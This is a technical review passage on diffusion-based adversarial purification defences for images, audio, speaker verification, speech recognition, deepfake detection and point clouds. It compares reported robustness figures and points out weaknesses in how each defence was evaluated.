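Training starts with a slightly noisy image $x_1$ and adds more noise to get $x_2$. The generator estimates the clean image from $x_2$, and the program adds noise to this estimate to produce a counterpart of $x_1$. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the counterpart from the real $x_1$, while a structural-similarity term rewards the generator for making the two similar. Khalili and colleagues first tried adding noise only once during training, but the generator learned to copy its input, and robustness fell by more than half.

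LightPure takes about 200 milliseconds per image, including classification. Khalili and colleagues report that it is up to ten times faster than DiffPure, which they ran with only 10 to 30 steps. DiffPure would take longer with the full 100 steps. But LightPure must be trained separately for each kind of image, while DiffPure can use an existing diffusion model.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about four points from the classifier's 94.37%. Robust accuracy averages more than 80% across CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs under an attack described as grey-box, in which the attacker knows the defence's design but computes the perturbation using a different classifier. Full-access attacks, which use exact gradients averaged over 20 runs, reduce accuracy more, especially on CIFAR-10.

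LightPure's small loss of clean accuracy and its weakness to full-access attacks may both come from adding little noise. If its colour values run from −1 to 1, its published settings add about as much noise as DiffPure does at $t^* = 0.05$, half of DiffPure's usual $t^*$ for CIFAR-10.

Khalili and colleagues consider full-access attacks unrealistic for mobile systems because such attacks require physical access to the device. But if the device is sold to the public, an attacker could buy one and try to extract the networks from it.

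## Purifying audio, speech and point clouds

DiffPure adds noise to an input and then denoises it, which can work on any kind of data with a trained diffusion model. Researchers have applied this method to speech recordings and three-dimensional shapes. The mathematics is almost the same, but the attacks and the measures of success are different.

### AudioPure and spoken digits

A digital recording of speech is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which adds noise to this waveform and removes it with DiffWave, a published diffusion model for audio. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The paper's main task was to recognise the spoken digits zero to nine in clips of about one second.

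AudioPure uses only the first three of the 200 steps in DiffWave's schedule. These steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 to a waveform scaled from −1 to 1. The attacker can change each value by up to 0.002, so the noise's standard deviation is about 12 times the largest allowed perturbation, compared with five times for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks use 100-step PGD and, when the system has a purifier, compute gradients through it. FAKEBOB uses only the system's outputs.

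| Defence | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ of 0.002 | $\ell_2$ of 0.253 | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

Changing all 16,000 values by 0.002 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 0.253, so the $\ell_2$ limit allows everything that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, and more. AudioPure scores the same under both. Either AudioPure is insensitive to the type of perturbation, or the attack did not exploit the additional perturbations that the $\ell_2$ limit allows.

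Wu and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was. The method may work even less well for a purifier that takes a few long steps. In a direction where clean audio hardly varies, an ideal denoiser removes half the noise in the first of AudioPure's three steps, two thirds of the rest in the second, and the remainder in the third. The adjoint method has to reconstruct the intermediate recordings from the final one, and it can't recover what the last step removed completely.

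However, the gradients carried some useful information, because accuracy fell to zero when the attacker could change each value by 0.05. Averaging the gradients over more runs made little difference, but the same was true of DiffPure in its original tests.

Wu and colleagues also certified a version that uses much more noise and takes a vote over 100,000 noisy copies. It guarantees the correct label for 40% of clips against perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.25, almost the same limit as in the attack test.

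### Adapting the method to sound

Copying DiffPure directly left the purified recordings noisy. Ho and colleagues' two variances for the reverse noise work about equally well for images, but DiffWave needs the smaller one. The choice matters more for AudioPure because it uses only the start of the schedule, where the two variances differ most. At the second step, the smaller variance is a third of the larger.

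Recordings also vary in length, while most image diffusion models expect a fixed size. DiffWave can process clips of any length. Wu and colleagues tested it on 100 recordings of four keywords, taken from a collection of clips lasting 0.48 to 1.92 seconds. Clean accuracy was 91%, but robust accuracy was 61% under a short ten-step attack.

Another option is to convert the sound into a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of each frequency at each moment, and purify the spectrogram as an image. This gave 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was 71% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 49% under the $\ell_2$ attack. Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram discards information the purifier needs. The two versions also use different diffusion models, so this may not be the only reason.

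Purified audio also has to sound acceptable to listeners, who can hear a steady hiss that doesn't affect a classifier. In one test on speech from YouTube videos, AudioPure distorted recordings about 13 times as much as the attack had.

### Verifying a speaker's identity

A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It computes a similarity score and accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers, so lower is better. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%, and an attack can push it above that by making impostors score higher than genuine speakers.

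Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, introduced DAP, a purifier that trains on attacked speech. That paper describes DAP as adding noise first, like DiffPure. But *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, which has the same first author, describes DAP as skipping this stage and running the whole reverse process directly on the attacked recording.

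In the original test on 1,000 pairs of recordings, PGD raised the EER from 0.83% to 91.68%. DAP lowered it to 3.34% after brief training and to 7.09% after longer training, though the longer training did less harm to genuine speech. Adding only Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered it to 3.73%, so DAP's main advantage was sound quality. Five listeners judged 50 purified recordings and heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases and significant noise in 12%.

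The attackers in that test did not know about DAP. The 2026 paper used a different attack, MI-FGSM, a form of PGD with momentum. The table shows EERs in percent after 50 attack steps.

| Defence | Genuine speech | Attack on the verifier alone | Attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 69.35 |
| DAP | 1.65 | 28.15 | Not reported |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
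| Gaussian noise of 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| PnP, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

The same researchers tested AudioPure without its denoising stage. Under the attack on the verifier alone, one step of noise gave an EER of 4.05% without denoising and 3.85% with it. With three steps, the EER was lower without denoising (5.95%) than with it (7.00%). They conclude that the forward noise provides most of the robustness.

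The denoiser seems to have removed very little of the added noise in this experiment. One step of AudioPure adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as the plain-noise defence in the table, and the two defences produced recordings of almost identical measured quality. The network was probably trained on spoken digits, which would explain why it performed poorly on ordinary conversation.

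The conclusion also fails for an attacker who knows about the purifier. Attacking the whole system raised the EER to 41.60% with plain noise but only to 10.40% with AudioPure. This gap is surprising if the two outputs are so similar. The denoising network may be doing more to obstruct the attacker's gradients than to remove the perturbation. Researchers could check this by applying AudioPure to the recordings that defeated plain noise.

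PnP, the purifier that the 2026 paper proposes, replaces part of the random noise with noise that a network chooses for each recording:

$$\hat x = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Big(\lambda\,u(x) + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\varepsilon\Big)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the network's output after rescaling, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The network trains on pairs of clean and attacked recordings. Its loss is low when a fixed verifier scores both purified versions as similar to the clean original. PnP needs no denoising, so it can process a minute of speech in under a second.

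PnP is about as robust as AudioPure and harms genuine speech less. However, the published description of the attack on the whole system doesn't mention averaging over noise draws. All the defences in that test add random noise, so averaging might raise their EERs further.

### Transcribing speech

A speech recogniser has to get a whole sequence of words right, and noise can hide the brief sounds that distinguish one word from another. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) counted errors by character instead. They attacked recordings of 900 sentences to make Deep Speech, an open-source recogniser, transcribe a chosen phrase such as "open all doors", then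 purified the recordings with DiffWave.

Without purification, the attack produced the exact target phrase for 71% to 94% of recordings, depending on their length. Two diffusion steps reduced this to zero, but the transcripts remained poor. For sentences of three to four seconds, character accuracy rose from 21% to only 40% on attacked recordings and fell from 86% to 67% on clean ones. Blocking the target phrase is much easier than recovering the correct transcript, because a single wrong letter counts as a failed attack. The attack also did not take the purifier into account.

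The harm to clean speech depends heavily on the recogniser. One diffusion step lowered Deep Speech's character accuracy by about ten points on the same sentences. The 2026 speaker-verification paper tested the same amount of noise on Whisper, a newer recogniser. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, Whisper's word error rate was 3.88% without purification and 3.20% with AudioPure. On attacked YouTube speech, purification raised the error rate from 4.69% to 8.64%. Those attacks targeted the speaker verifier, so the figures measure how well purification preserves the words, not whether it can protect Whisper from attacks aimed at it.

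Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *WavePurifier*, a purifier for longer speech that treats different frequency bands separately. They report lower character and word error rates than with existing defences.

### Synthetic voices

Detectors of synthetic speech rely on faint traces of the software that generated it, and a purifier may erase those traces along with the perturbation. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore purify each recording lightly at first. If the detector's score changes a lot, they purify the original recording strongly. Otherwise they do no further purification.

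With the AASIST detector, this gave an EER of 4.25% under PGD aimed at the detector alone. A BPDA+EOT attack on the whole system raised it to 25.00%, even with only 20 steps and eight runs per gradient. This attack kept the change in score just below the threshold, so only a third of attacked recordings received strong purification, down from 93%. The purifier also copies the phase of each frequency directly from the input, so perturbations can pass through in the phase, and BPDA may not have fully exploited this. Rounding the waveform's values to fewer levels, a far simpler defence, gave an EER of 16.67% under an adaptive attack.

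Systems that clone a voice from a short sample have a similar problem. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024), purification reduced attack success from over 99% to below 3%. But normal speech quickly lost its resemblance to the speaker as the number of diffusion steps grew.

### Point clouds

A point cloud represents an object's surface as a set of points, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners on self-driving cars produce such data. In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced a diffusion purifier for point clouds and tested it on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. They used 1,024 points per object, which makes 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Unlike pixels, the points have no fixed order or grid.

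Adding noise to a point cloud moves every point a little in a random direction, so a sharp surface becomes a fuzzy layer. Denoising pulls the points back towards a plausible surface. PointDP uses the first ten of 200 diffusion steps. Shapes have no colour or texture to guide the denoiser, so the denoiser also receives a numerical summary of the whole object. Another network computes this summary from the attacked points without the added noise, so the perturbation can still affect the denoiser through the summary.

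An attacker can move, add or remove points. Denoising can pull an added point onto the surface, where it does little harm. Removal is harder to correct because PointDP doesn't create new points, so the remaining ones have to spread out to cover the gap.

The table gives accuracies in percent for three base classifiers. The point clouds lie in a cube with sides of length 2, and the attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.05, except in the row for removed points. NAttack uses only the system's outputs.

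| Defence and attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointDP, no attack | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| PointDP, PGD on the classifier alone | 78.1 | 80.3 | 77.2 |
| PointDP, PGD through the purifier | 77.1 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| PointDP, NAttack | 75.2 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| PointDP, removed points | 61.3 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial training, NAttack | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

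Knowing about the purifier helped the attacker by only about one point, whereas on CIFAR-10 it helped by 19 points against DiffPure even in the original tests. With DGCNN, NAttack did more damage than the attack with full access. The difference is only about six of the 128 objects tested, but this kind of result is the usual warning sign of unreliable gradients. Sun and colleagues call the attack through the purifier "BPDA", but it uses the adjoint method.

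The classifiers also obstruct gradients. DGCNN and PCT group each point with its nearest neighbours, and the gradient doesn't capture how moving a point would change the groups. Adversarial training therefore appeared to work on them until NAttack cut their accuracy to about 6%. PointDP protects the same classifiers, so PGD may also be too weak a test of PointDP.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP relies on obscured gradients and that stronger attacks might break it. They argue that enough randomness can still make a good defence. This argument holds only if no single perturbation works across most of the random draws, which their tests don't establish.

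*PCLD* (Gülşen and Cengiz, 2024) extends the idea by denoising after each layer of the classifier, and its reported results match or exceed those of existing defences. *PWAVEP* (2026) treats the points as a connected network, smooths those that look moderately suspicious and deletes the most suspicious, all without a diffusion model.

### Tests still to be run

Of the purifiers discussed here, AudioPure and PointDP have been tested most thoroughly, but both evaluations depend on adjoint gradients. The published attacks on DAP and on Kühne and colleagues' speech-recognition defence do not account for the purifier at all.

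| Purifier | Most informed attack | Untried test |
|---|---|---|
| AudioPure on digits | PGD with adjoint gradients and EOT | Exact gradients with EOT |
| DAP | Attack on the verifier alone | Any attack through the purifier |
| PnP | 50 steps through the whole system | Averaging over many noise draws |
| DiffWave for speech recognition | Attack on the recogniser alone | Any attack through the purifier |
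| Kayhan and Yan's purifier | BPDA+EOT, 20 steps | Exact gradients, including phase |
| PointDP | PGD and AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | Exact gradients and a smooth substitute for neighbour selection |

None of these evaluations uses the attacks that lowered the results on images, such as *DiffAttack* or the corrected gradients of Kassis and colleagues. A stronger test of AudioPure would take fairly little compute. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step needs 12,000 forward passes through AudioPure's denoising network for each recording, compared with 400,000 for each image when the same attack is used on DiffPure.
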